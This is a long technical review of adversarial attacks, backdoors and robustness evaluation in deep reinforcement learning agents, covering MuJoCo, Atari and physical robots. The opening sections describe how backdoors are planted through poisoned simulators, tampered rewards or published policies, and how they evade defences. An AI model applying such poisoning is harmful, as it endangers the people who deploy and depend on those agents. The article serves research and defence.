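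The experiment lacks the control that Kiourti and colleagues ran, in which an ordinary player faces the same trigger. Standing still is probably harmless by itself, because Gleave and colleagues found that motionless opponents almost never won in You Shall Not Pass or Sumo.

This backdoor is weaker than the Atari ones and harder to plant. In the ants' race, the victim still won 44% of games after the trigger when the poisoning rate was 10%, and 26% when it was 40%. A longer pause works better, but people are more likely to notice it.

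### Which of these attackers could exist?

The pixel patch is the least convincing part of the Atari tests. An attacker who can add it to the agent's screen during play can usually alter other pixels too, and so could make the agent fail without a backdoor. Unlike an ordinary observation attack, though, the patch requires no access to the agent's network during play and no computation for each frame. A trigger that anyone can show to a camera, or perform while playing against the agent, is a more serious threat.

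Daze's MuJoCo trigger is even more artificial because it is an extra number added to the end of the observation. A Hopper agent would receive 12 numbers instead of the documented 11. Rathbun and colleagues chose this trigger to compare attacks, not triggers. The MuJoCo success rates therefore show that an agent can learn the hidden behavior, but not that anyone could trigger it through a robot's joint sensors.

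SleeperNets requires an intruder on the machine where the agent trains. Such intrusions are possible, but an intruder with that much access could also steal or replace the finished policy. *BAFFLE* (2022), which hides backdoors in recorded training data, criticises earlier work for often assuming that attackers can hack the environment or manipulate training.

BackdooRL's attacker only has to publish a policy that someone else downloads, or accept a contract to train one. Researchers routinely download policies. *PolicyGuard*, for instance, took its ordinary Atari and MuJoCo agents from public repositories. A user who receives only the finished network has no training record to inspect.

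The right threat model for a downloaded environment depends on what the package contains. An Atari emulator supplies both the picture and the score, and the standard MuJoCo tasks include reward code. A malicious maker of either could therefore change both observations and rewards, and TrojDRL's weaker attacker needs nothing more. Kiourti and colleagues described this danger in 2019. Daze extends it to robotics teams that download only the physics engine and write their own rewards. Of the threat models tested, a malicious environment or engine best fits developers who download their simulators, although neither paper reports an attack outside the laboratory.

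All these tests also assume a developer who looks at little besides the average return. A developer who plotted individual rewards might detect SleeperNets, because its changes to them can grow very large, as Rathbun, Amato and Oprea acknowledge. Daze doesn't change the rewards but breaks the link between actions and their effects. The standard MuJoCo tasks have no randomness after the starting pose, so a developer could check for this by playing the same torques from the same pose several times and treating any difference in the results as suspicious.

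Rathbun and colleagues reply that Daze's changes could pass for domain randomisation, which is common in robotics training, but they didn't test whether the changes would fool a developer. They recommend simulators whose code developers can read, though they warn that a developer who reads the code can still miss tampering. MuJoCo is open source, so developers can check the code of the engine itself.

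### Defences on the same tasks

The first defences came from image classification and mostly failed. Kiourti and colleagues tried activation clustering, which looks for a separate group of unusual patterns inside the network, on a poisoned Breakout agent. Only 0.025% of the training data was poisoned, which was too few examples to form a group. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that forces one particular output, found something close to the real patch, but it failed when the backdoor made the agent act at random, because the patch then didn't force any single output.

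Retraining on ordinary games doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. Wang and colleagues retrained their BackdooRL victims on 1,000 such games. The victims' win rate after the trigger then rose by 7 to 15 percentage points in three contests and fell by 5 in the fourth, and further retraining changed almost nothing. The trigger rarely appears in ordinary games, so the victim has few chances to unlearn its response.

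*PolicyCleanse* (2022) instead trains an opponent to search for moves that make the victim fail, much as an adversarial policy does. The method detected backdoors in several two-player contests but is sensitive to attackers who adapt to it. The paper argues that adapting would make a backdoor weaker and easier to notice.

Several 2026 defences work while the agent is acting. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) looks for shifts in the policy's action probabilities rather than for the trigger, and reports better results than earlier methods against several attacks. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses planning to search for triggers in MuJoCo races and Atari, and raised no false alarms on clean agents. *PolicyGuard* tries to detect a backdoor from the first few bad steps, before the agent fails. Its test agents have backdoors modelled on the attacks TrojDRL (2019) and BackdooRL (2021).

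Some defences need clean training data to learn what normal observations look like, and a developer whose only simulator is malicious has none. Rathbun and colleagues argue that no existing defence applies directly to Daze, based on this problem and on earlier work in which attackers evaded two general defences. They didn't test this claim by running any defence against Daze.

### Did a backdoor reach physical robots?

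Rathbun and colleagues trained two Daze-poisoned policies in PyBullet, another physics simulator, and ran them on real robots. A TurtleBot2, a small wheeled robot, had to let another robot pass before crossing an intersection. A Fetch robot had to carry a ball on a plate to a table. Both used a depth camera, which measures distances, and the trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling.

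In simulation, the backdoors succeeded 92% and 93% of the time. Nominal return fell by 5% at the intersection and 11% in the ball task. On the real robots, both policies performed their tasks when the foam was absent. With the foam in view, the TurtleBot drove into the other robot, and the Fetch turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

The hardware evidence consists of videos and speeds recorded over two runs per task, so there is no physical success rate to compare with the simulated 92%. Rathbun and colleagues also built the rooms to match the simulator closely, with flat walls that hid background objects. They didn't report how an unpoisoned robot reacts to the foam, and an unfamiliar object might confuse any policy. The backdoor is still the more likely cause, because both robots did what the attacker had chosen.

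The Daze paper claims to be the first to transfer such a backdoor from simulation to a physical robot. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) also reports a backdoor on a real robot, a TurtleBot3, so the claim is open to question. It found that fixed triggers often fail when the attacker can alter the camera image but not the robot's other sensors. The Daze robots used only a depth camera, so no other sensor reading could conflict with the trigger.

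## How reliable is a reported robustness score?

Apart from sampling error, the return an agent earns under attack is an upper limit on its worst-case return, and a certified bound is a lower limit. Trying more attackers can lower the upper limit but never raise it, so a high score may mean that the agent is robust or only that the attackers were weak. If the two limits are equal, they give the exact worst-case return, but most papers report only the upper limit.

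### Existing defences against 2,328 attackers

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* tested every defence against 2,328 learned attackers on each of three MuJoCo tasks: 432 Robust Sarsa, 600 SA-RL and 1,296 PA-AD. Earlier studies used 30, 50 or 216. The paper describes each attacker as having its own settings, but the settings it lists allow only 776 combinations, so the total apparently counts three training runs of each. The attacks took about 33,000 CPU-hours, or almost four years on one processor, not counting the search for good defended agents.

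The table gives the nominal return and then the lowest return under any of the three types of attack. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial are the paper's own methods, which adjust the weight of the robustness penalty during training.

| Defence | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA regularisation | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
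| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |

On Walker2d, the agent with SA regularisation lost 93% of its return. On HalfCheetah, where falling doesn't end the episode, the agent trained with WocaR-RL's own loss alone finished with a return of −89, which means its torque penalties outweighed its forward progress. With the SA penalty added, the same method kept a return of 4,397.

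An earlier test, *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024), ranked the three basic defences differently. It used four kinds of attack on Hopper and Walker2d and averaged the rescaled returns. Under the most damaging attack, WocaR-RL scored 0.342, SA regularisation 0.266 and RADIAL 0.133. In the 2026 test, WocaR-RL came last on both tasks, so the two papers support different choices of defence. The reason for the difference is unclear, but each group trained its own agents and attackers, and the 2024 version of WocaR-RL may have included a smoothness penalty that the 2026 version lacked.

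PA-AD used two-thirds of the computing time but was seldom the most damaging attack. Across all eight defences and three tasks, Robust Sarsa produced the lowest return in 13 of 24 cases, SA-RL in eight and PA-AD in three, often by small margins. Robust Sarsa did best even though the researchers had already discarded agents that performed poorly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers. Researchers who test a defence only against the newest attack may therefore miss the worst result.

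Searching through so many attackers also introduces a small error in the other direction. The Walker2d agent's return under SA-RL varied by about 2,100 points from episode to episode, so an average over 1,000 episodes is uncertain by about 66 points. If all 2,328 attackers were equally strong, the lowest of their averages would be more than 200 points too low by chance. Running the strongest attacker again on new episodes would remove this error, which is very small compared with the fall from 6,129 to 401.

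### How the researchers chose the agents

These results don't prove that SA regularisation fails on Walker2d in general. The researchers retrained every defence themselves, for 2 million steps and with the same small network. They tried various settings, kept the agents with high nominal returns, and removed those that did badly against the 40 Robust Sarsa attackers. They then ran the full test on the remaining agents and reported the one with the highest return under attack.

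This procedure can distort the scores in two ways. The last step makes a defence look better than it usually is, because it reports the best finalist. The first step can make a defence look worse, because a heavier robustness penalty usually lowers the nominal return. An SA agent that walked more slowly but resisted the attackers might have been discarded before anyone attacked it.

The new RaC methods also have a setting, the tolerance η, that specifies the share of nominal return the agent may lose under attack. Against Robust Sarsa on Walker2d, RaC-SA scored 4,858 with η at 10%, 4,564 at 20% and 1,679 at 50%. On HalfCheetah, 50% worked best. The main results use the best of these three values for each task. A developer could choose η the same way with in-house attackers, but would then need new attackers to measure the chosen agent's robustness.

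### What an average can hide

The attacked returns in the table are interquartile means, which average the returns left after discarding the lowest and highest quarters. Agarwal and colleagues recommended this measure in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) for summarising a small number of training runs without letting one outlier dominate. The 2026 test applies it to individual episodes under attack, where the extreme results it discards may matter most.

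For RaC-SA on Walker2d, the interquartile mean under Robust Sarsa is 4,858 and the standard deviation is 1,823. A robot that fell almost at once in one episode out of six, earning nothing, and earned 4,858 in all the others would have the same interquartile mean and a standard deviation of about 1,810. The reported figures therefore don't rule out a failure rate that would matter a great deal to the robot's owner.

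The same calculation can make a weak agent look worse. The SA agent's score of 401 on Walker2d has a standard deviation of 2,097. An agent that scored 6,000 in one episode out of six and 400 in the rest would have nearly the same standard deviation and an interquartile mean of 400, but an ordinary mean of about 1,330. The actual returns may follow some other pattern. A plot of all 1,000 episodes, or just the share in which the robot fell, would settle whether they do.

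### One agent or many training runs?

A standard deviation across episodes measures how much one agent's performance varies, but not how much performance varies between agents trained by the same method. Henderson and colleagues pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018) that training runs differing only in their random seed, the number used to initialize the random number generator, can produce agents of very different quality.

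As an invented example, suppose a defence produces a robust agent in 30% of training runs and a fragile one in the other 70%. Someone who trains once and uses the result will probably get a fragile agent. The chance that a paper reports a robust one depends on its procedure:

| What the paper reports | Chance that the reported agent is robust |
|---|---|
| The only agent trained | 30% |
| The best of three | 66% |
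| The median of 15 | 5% |

Running more test episodes measures the same agent more precisely, but it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Sun and colleagues trained each PPO agent 15 times and reported the median, because it best describes a typical run. *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* (Liu, Lee and Sarkar, 2024) instead averaged over six random seeds, with 100 episodes each, for five algorithms on five MuJoCo tasks. An average uses all the data, but it may not be near any agent's score. For example, if two agents keep 4,000 points and four keep 400, the average is 1,600.

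Attacking a single agent is enough to support a claim about that agent, or to show that an attack can work. Many people use KataGo, for example, so a fault in it matters even if another training run would not have produced it. But a claim that one training method produces more robust agents than another is about all the agents each method might produce, and one agent from each is very weak evidence for it.

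### RoAd-RL and the area under the curve

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) offer a software library for running such tests in a uniform way. They trained agents with DQN, PPO and SAC, another common algorithm, on two tasks. In LunarLander, the agent lands a small spacecraft using eight readings. In the driving simulator highway-v0, it steers a car through traffic using 25 readings. They trained only one agent for each algorithm and task, and the three random seeds in the test vary only the episodes.

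They attacked the six agents with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes ten smaller gradient steps, and with JSMA, which changes only the most influential inputs. Their defences filter the observation after the attack and before it reaches the policy. They count 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, with "no attack" as a fourth attack setting. That total requires eight defence settings, but they list and report only seven, including "no defence".

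Their score combines the results at five perturbation budgets into one number. Plot the return against the budget ε, measure the area under the curve, and divide it by the area for the same agent without attack or defence. An invented agent might have these returns:

| ε | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 200 | 190 | 170 | 120 | 40 |

Between two neighbouring budgets, the area is the average of the two returns times the distance between the budgets:

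195 × 0.005 + 180 × 0.005 + 145 × 0.015 + 80 × 0.025 = 6.05

Without an attack, the area is 200 × 0.05 = 10, so the score is 0.605. The agent has lost 80% of its return at the largest budget, but a reader might infer from the score that it lost about 40%. A second agent could keep its full 200 points up to ε = 0.025, fall to −116 at 0.05, and get the same score. The score alone therefore can't help a developer choose between them, even though the second agent is better if only small errors are expected and the first is better if large ones are.

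The score also depends on the chosen budgets. The interval from 0.025 to 0.05 accounts for half the weight, while the two smallest intervals account for a tenth each. If the test had stopped at 0.025, the first agent would have scored 0.81 and the second would have scored 1.

### Scores above 1, exactly 1 and below 0

In LunarLander, the undefended PPO agent scored 1.282 under FGSM, 1.428 under PGD and 1.471 under JSMA, as if the attacks had made it better. Mohan and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. The agent was weak to begin with, averaging 122.5 points in its best 200 training episodes, compared with 273.4 for DQN and 286.0 for SAC. These attacks push an agent away from its preferred action, which does no harm if that action was bad.

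A weak agent also distorts the scale, because the score divides by the agent's unattacked return. With one of the filters, the same PPO agent scored about −16.6. Even if it averaged a very poor −500 points with the filter, its unattacked return would have been only about 30. For an agent with an unattacked return of 250, the same −500 would give a score of −2. If the unattacked return were negative, which is possible in LunarLander, the scale would reverse and a score above 1 would mean a worse result.

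The PPO agent in the driving simulator scored 1.000 in all 21 combinations of attack and defence, which Mohan and colleagues don't explain. Four of the filters cut the SAC agent's score in the same simulator to 0.55 or less, one of them to below 0.2, so it would be remarkable if the PPO agent were unaffected by all of them. The agent may choose the same actions whatever it observes, or a software fault may have kept the altered observations from reaching it. Feeding the agent random numbers and checking whether its actions change would help to distinguish these explanations.

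Several defences lowered scores more than the attacks did. The DQN agent in LunarLander scored 0.793 under FGSM without a defence and −2.018 with a detector that replaces suspicious observations with the last one it considered clean. With the detector, its score was almost the same under all three attacks, so the detector must have caused most of the loss. In the driving simulator, SAC scored 1.002 under FGSM without a defence, 0.541 when a filter averaged the last three observations, and 0.153 with the detector. Mohan and colleagues call averaging the most reliable defence in LunarLander, where it raised SAC's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. Averaging may have failed in the driving simulator because an average of the last three observations describes roughly where the other cars were one step ago.

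Even the improvements may be overstated. The library computes each attack from the policy alone and applies the defence afterwards, so the attack does not account for the filter. An attacker who knew that the filter averages observations could push three in a row in the same direction, and the average would preserve the change.

The PGD attack may also be weaker than it should be. It lowered DQN's LunarLander score only to 0.848, while the simpler FGSM lowered it to 0.793. Each of PGD's ten steps moves an input by a tenth of the budget, so unless the attack starts from a random point, an input reaches the limit only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. FGSM moves every input to the limit in one step. Mohan and colleagues instead interpret the result as a sign that one gradient step is enough. Liu and colleagues usefully checked their own PGD attack by raising the number of steps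 until adding more made no significant difference, which happened at 25.

Results from the same driving simulator can differ widely. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) found that FGSM cut a DQN agent's average reward from 30.63 to 5.87 and raised its collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50. In RoAd-RL, a DQN agent scored 0.969 under FGSM, a loss of about 3%. The two teams overlap, and both used the same training library. But the 2025 paper doesn't state its perturbation budget, and the agents came from different training runs, so the published figures don't show whether the later agent was more robust or the earlier attack was larger. The collision rate still shows what kind of failure the attack caused.

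### What a certificate guarantees

A certified bound holds against every attack of the permitted kind, including future ones. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies agents that act on Q-values, using randomised smoothing. The agent makes many copies of its observation, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and averages the Q-values over all the copies. If an attacker shifts the observation by much less than the noise does, the distribution of noisy copies hardly changes, so the average can't change much either.

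The size of shift that the agent is certain to withstand is the certified radius:

r = (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

Here q₁ and q₂ are the averaged Q-values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.03, q₁ = 0.84 and q₂ = 0.16, the radius is 0.015 × (1 + 1) = 0.03. The smoothed agent then takes the same action under any change whose length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is at most 0.03.

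That is a small change for an Atari screen. The usual attack may alter every pixel by up to 1/255. Over 28,224 inputs, this gives a change of length √28,224 / 255, or 0.66. For an agent that receives a single screen, the length is 0.33. In Pong, Wu and colleagues found that a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all agents. Even with q₁ at 0.999 and q₂ at 0.001, a σ of 0.03 gives a radius of only 0.09, less than either length. In Freeway, agents tolerated far more noise, and the well-defended ones had much larger radii.

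An unchanged action is not necessarily a good one, so Wu and colleagues also certify the return. One of their bounds treats the whole episode as a single function of the noise. For an episode of H steps in which the attacker may change each observation by a length of up to ε, the median attacked return is at least as high as a certain percentile of the return with noise alone:

p′ = Φ(−ε√H / σ)

With 400 steps, σ = 0.02 and ε = 0.001, p′ is Φ(−1), or 16%. The median return under the worst attack is no lower than the 16th percentile of returns without an attack. At ε = 0.003, p′ falls to 0.13%, roughly the return of the worst episode in 740. The guarantee still holds, but for most agents an episode that bad is close to total failure.

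A tighter method finds every action that an attacker could cause at each step and follows all the resulting branches to the end of the game. The lowest return on any branch is a guaranteed minimum. The number of branches grows quickly, however. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps give about a million. The method also requires a game without randomness, where the same action on the same screen always leads to the same next screen. The current versions of the Atari games don't meet this condition because they use sticky actions.

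In Freeway, these guaranteed minimums often equalled the returns that Wu and colleagues measured under attack, so the worst case is known for those agents and attack budgets. In Pong, the minimums were useful only for very small changes. Some agents with the same return under attack had very different guaranteed minimums, a difference that attack experiments alone would not have revealed.

All these guarantees apply only to the smoothed agent, so a developer who removes the averaging to save computing time loses them. They cover changes to observations within the stated length, but not pushes, altered physics or larger sensor faults. They also hold only with high probability, because the agent estimates its averages from a limited number of noisy copies.

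CROP's proof relies on an estimate. To rescale the Q-values, Wu and colleagues need the highest and lowest values the network can produce, which they estimate from a sample of states. Sun and colleagues show how much the certified radius depends on this estimate. With averaged Q-values of 3 and −3, σ = 0.1 and 100 noisy copies, the radius is 0.007 if the network's true range is −10 to 10. If the sampled states suggest a range of −3.5 to 3.5, the calculation gives 0.086, twelve times the correct value. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by counting each noisy copy as one vote for an action. The share of votes always lies between 0 and 1, so there is no range to estimate.

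Kumar, Levine and Feizi developed policy smoothing, a second approach, at about the same time. According to Sun and colleagues, that work showed that the proof for image classifiers doesn't carry over directly to an agent, and supplied another proof for the return. The original proof doesn't carry over directly because an attacker in a game can see what the earlier noise did before choosing the next change, whereas an attacker on a single image chooses the change before the noise is drawn.

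### Smoothed agents that played badly

Certificates guarantee little if the smoothed agent plays badly even without an attacker. Sun and colleagues tested this on Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner by smoothing agents that, as in earlier work, had been trained without noise. The table gives average returns, rescaled so that an ordinary unattacked DQN agent scores 1. S-DQN, their own method, trains a network to remove the noise before the agent acts.

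| Agent | No attack | PGD, ε = 0.02 | PGD, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary DQN, smoothed afterwards | 0.424 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary DQN with S-DQN | 0.989 | 0.660 | 0.377 |
| RADIAL | 0.926 | 0.770 | 0.210 |
| RADIAL, smoothed afterwards | 0.310 | 0.281 | 0.240 |
| RADIAL with S-DQN | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.735 |

Smoothing RADIAL afterwards reduced its ordinary return by two-thirds, but at ε = 0.05 the smoothed version scored slightly higher under attack than the original, 0.240 against 0.210. A paper that reported only the attacked return at that ε could have presented smoothing as an improvement.

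Some earlier tests of smoothed agents also used an unsuitable attack, standard PGD, which computes its perturbation for the clean observation even though the agent acts on noisy copies. Sun and colleagues add the same kind of noise before computing the gradient. The table below shows the effect on S-DQN at ε = 0.05.

| Game | No attack | Standard PGD | PGD adapted to smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
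| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

On average, the standard attack reduced the return by 23.6% and the adapted attack by 61.8%. In Freeway, testing with only the standard attack would have made the agent look almost immune.

The adaptation made no significant difference to agents trained with PPO on MuJoCo tasks. For these agents, Sun and colleagues train with noise from the start and use the median torque over the noisy copies, a method they call S-PPO. It raised the score under the most damaging attack from 0.266 to 0.604 when combined with SA regularisation, but only from 0.132 to 0.226 when applied to ordinary PPO. The certificate for individual actions is also weaker. Torques are continuous, so almost any change in the observation alters them a little, and the proof can only guarantee that each torque stays within a range.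 It does not show that the robot stays upright everywhere within that range.

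## Can an agent look robust because the task hardly needs its sensors?

An observation attack cannot lower the score of an agent that ignores its observations, whatever the attacker's budget. The coin-tossing agent in the three-room example was immune for this reason, and it still earned 50 of a possible 100 points. An agent can also look robust because it already performs so badly that an attack can hardly lower its score. Zhang and colleagues used plain adversarial training on one Walker2d agent, which scored −113 without an attack and −114.5 under their strongest attack.

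An open-loop controller plays out a fixed pattern of commands, so no false observation can change what it does. Its return, J_open, is therefore a lower limit on what the best policy can earn under attack:

max over π of min over h of J(π, h) ≥ J_open

Here π ranges over all policies, including those with a clock or a memory. The limit holds for every perturbation budget and, apart from sampling error, needs no further proof. If a defended agent's attacked return is below J_open, the agent would have done better by ignoring its sensors. On some of the standard tasks, J_open is surprisingly high.

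### How the oscillators walk

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, gave each joint an oscillator, a formula that produces a smooth, repeating movement. The target angle of joint i at time t is

q_i(t) = a_i · sin(θ_i(t) + φ_i) + b_i

The amplitude a_i sets how far the joint swings, b_i is the middle of the swing, and φ_i sets its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θ_i advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is not, so a leg can swing forward quickly and push back slowly. All joints share these two speeds. On Hopper, this leaves seven numbers to choose: three amplitudes, two timing shifts (the first is always zero) and the two speeds.

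A search algorithm, CMA-ES, chooses the numbers. It tries 30 sets at a time, measures the return of each, and concentrates the next 30 around the more successful ones. A second formula then turns each target angle into a torque:

torque = k_p · (target angle − actual angle) − k_d · joint speed

On Hopper, k_p is 10 and k_d is 0.5. If a joint should be at 0.30 radians but is at 0.25 and moving at 0.4 radians per second, the torque is 10 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

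This second formula does read the joint's angle and speed, so the controller still uses some sensor data. Raffin and colleagues treat this formula as part of the robot, since real motors usually accept target positions. The standard observation attack would not affect it, because that attack changes only the policy's inputs. An attacker with access to the motor controller could still disturb the robot.

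The table gives average returns over ten training runs of one million steps each. Swimmer is a jointed snake that moves through a fluid.

| Task | Oscillators | Oscillators, three times the search | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 2,130 | 796 | 4,514 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 4,003 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,056 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 357 | 334 | 240 |
| Walker2d | 1,508 | 2,500 | 1,817 | 3,192 |

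Across the five tasks, the oscillators do about as well as PPO while using roughly 1/800 as many parameters. SAC scores far higher on every task except Swimmer. PPO's figures for Hopper and Walker2d are identical, down to the standard error, so one of them is probably a copying mistake.

The oscillators' match with PPO also depends on the short training. The undefended PPO agents of Zhang and colleagues averaged 3,168 on Hopper and 4,620 on Walker2d, well above the oscillators' scores. The survival bonus, worth up to 1,000 points on Walker2d, also inflates the oscillators' scores, so a return of 1,508 could mean walking at only about half a metre per second.

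### Defended agents compared with the oscillators

Even so, the oscillators get higher returns than many defended agents do under attack. The next table compares them with the seven defences that were tested against 2,328 learned attackers per task, using each defence's lowest return under attack.

| Task | Oscillators | Defences below that | Oscillators, three times the search | Defences below that |
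|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 1 of 7 | 4,003 | 3 of 7 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 6 of 7 | 2,056 | 7 of 7 |
| Walker2d | 1,508 | 3 of 7 | 2,500 | 3 of 7 |

The comparison is rough, because the two groups averaged returns differently and may have used different versions of the tasks, and only the oscillators had the position controller. But the pattern also appears in older results on Hopper. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the strongest attack reduced the return of an agent with SA regularisation to 1,076 and that of the best defended agent to 1,772. Oscillators found with a longer search score higher than both.

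On Walker2d, four defended agents still scored between 3,866 and 4,644 points under attack, far more than the oscillators earn. Those agents must be getting useful information from their sensors even while an attacker falsifies the readings. A high return under attack on Hopper is much weaker evidence of this.

However, a defended Hopper agent with a standard policy network still needs its sensors. The network has no clock or memory, so if it didn't use its observations, it could not produce a rhythm and the robot would almost certainly fall. It needs the joint readings at least to determine where the robot is in its stride. A network with a memory could keep time without them. In the same 2021 paper, adding a memory to an agent trained with ATLA raised its Hopper return under the strongest attack from 976 to 1,224. The memory may have served as a clock, but it could also have helped the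 agent compare readings over time.

### A useless sensor that SAC depended on

Raffin and colleagues then corrupted one sensor, the first number in the observation. They added random noise of various strengths or fixed the reading at 0 or 5. SAC's return fell quickly. Among the learned agents, PPO and a method with linear policies declined least. The oscillators were unaffected.

Raffin and colleagues also trained SAC with random noise on that sensor from the start. This agent coped much better with the corrupted sensor, and they conclude that it had learned to ignore the sensor. The oscillators' success without the sensor also suggests that the task hardly requires it, even though ordinary SAC had come to depend on it.

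These were sensor faults rather than attacks, since nobody searched for the most harmful reading. But they show that an agent's vulnerability can come from an input it doesn't need, in which case the simplest remedy is to remove that input. They also suggest that a defence can raise a score by training the agent to ignore sensors the task hardly needs. The penalty in SA regularisation is zero for a policy that ignores its observations completely, so the agent can reduce the penalty by ignoring those sensors, with little loss of reward. That is a sensible adaptation to the task, but it may not help a robot that needs those sensors to stay upright on uneven ground.

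The oscillators are open-loop controllers, so they can't detect a push or get up after a fall. Their return also dropped when the researchers pushed the robots with a force of 5 newtons about 50 times per episode.

### The test on a real quadruped

Raffin and colleagues also tried both methods on a cat-sized, four-legged robot with eight joints and springs between the motors and limbs. They trained the controllers in PyBullet for one million steps, with forward distance as the reward, and ran each on the real robot for ten episodes.

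| Controller | Speed in simulation | Speed on the robot | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s | 5% |
| Oscillators | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s | 65% |

In a five-second episode, the robot moved about 20 centimetres with SAC and about 1.8 metres with the oscillators. The oscillators produced the fastest walk recorded on this robot.

No one attacked either controller, so the result measures the reality gap, not security. It is also weak evidence about sensors. The simulator modelled the springs but not the behaviour of the motors, and SAC had learned to send rapidly changing commands that real motors couldn't follow. The oscillators' commands are smooth by design. Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out domain randomisation and special rewards, which engineers commonly use to prevent such failures. Learned controllers trained with more care do walk on physical quadrupeds.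 The test does show that the ranking of two controllers in simulation can reverse on hardware even without an attacker, so a ranking of defences in simulation needs checking on hardware too.

### Linear policies on the same tasks

The MuJoCo tasks are also simple enough to do without a neural network. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained linear policies, in which each torque is a weighted sum of the sensor readings plus a constant. Hopper has 11 readings and three torques, so its policy needs 36 numbers. The linear policy scored 3,651 on Hopper and 5,234 on Walker2d, compared with 3,668 and 5,594 for a published neural network. It was also slightly behind on HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, and well ahead on Swimmer.

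*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) found good linear policies with an even simpler method. The method picks a small random change to all the weights, runs one episode with the change added and one with it subtracted, and moves the weights towards whichever did better. On Humanoid, this produced average returns above 11,500, the highest reported at the time. On HalfCheetah, however, it reached only about 5,000, where SAC reached 11,500, and on Walker2d it succeeded with only about 20 of 100 random seeds.

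Linear policies show that the rule connecting sensors to torques can be very simple, but they still use their sensors, so they don't show that a task can do without them. Their simplicity would make them a useful baseline for robustness tests, because researchers can calculate exactly how far a permitted attack could shift each torque, which is rarely possible for a neural network. Neither group falsified its policies' observations, so how well linear policies withstand attacks is an open question, and a policy with large weights could be very fragile.

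Both groups also found that high returns on these tasks can be misleading. A Humanoid that stands still for a whole episode collects almost 5,000 points in survival bonuses, so a return near 5,000 under attack could come from a robot that has stopped walking. Mania and colleagues found some Humanoid policies that hopped on one leg or walked backwards. Recht concluded in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the benchmarks reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning a reasonable way to walk.

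Rajeswaran and colleagues blamed the narrow range of starting positions. Their robots always began upright and close to a normal stride, and episodes ended when they fell, so the policies learned little about other situations. The policies looked competent when nothing unexpected happened, but a small push made the walker fall, and it couldn't get up. When the researchers started some episodes with the robot lying down and stopped ending episodes after a fall, the policies learned to stand up and withstood pushes better.

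### Memorised button presses in Atari

Atari games are even more predictable, because without sticky actions the same button presses always produce the same game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* tests an algorithm called the Brute, which exploits this by recording every sequence it has tried, following the best one so far, and occasionally trying a random change. The table compares the Brute with DQN on the paper's five games, with and without sticky actions.

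| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

The Brute beats DQN in two games when the emulator is fully predictable, but in none when sticky actions are used. DQN's scores barely change, so DQN was not relying on a memorised sequence. Starting each game with a random number of idle steps is a weaker precaution, because everything after the start remains predictable, and it has no effect in Freeway.

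The precautions only help if everyone uses them. Irpan (2018) criticised the results of Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to promising positions by resetting the game or replaying the actions that led there. Its developers compared scores obtained without sticky actions to earlier scores obtained with them. The same problem affects robustness papers, because a return under attack in a predictable game isn't comparable with one in a game with sticky actions.

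### Holding the joystick up in Freeway

Sticky actions, which randomly repeat an agent's previous action, can't expose an agent that always presses the same button, because the repeat changes nothing. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) notes this exception in its tests of random repeats as a way to disrupt memorising agents.

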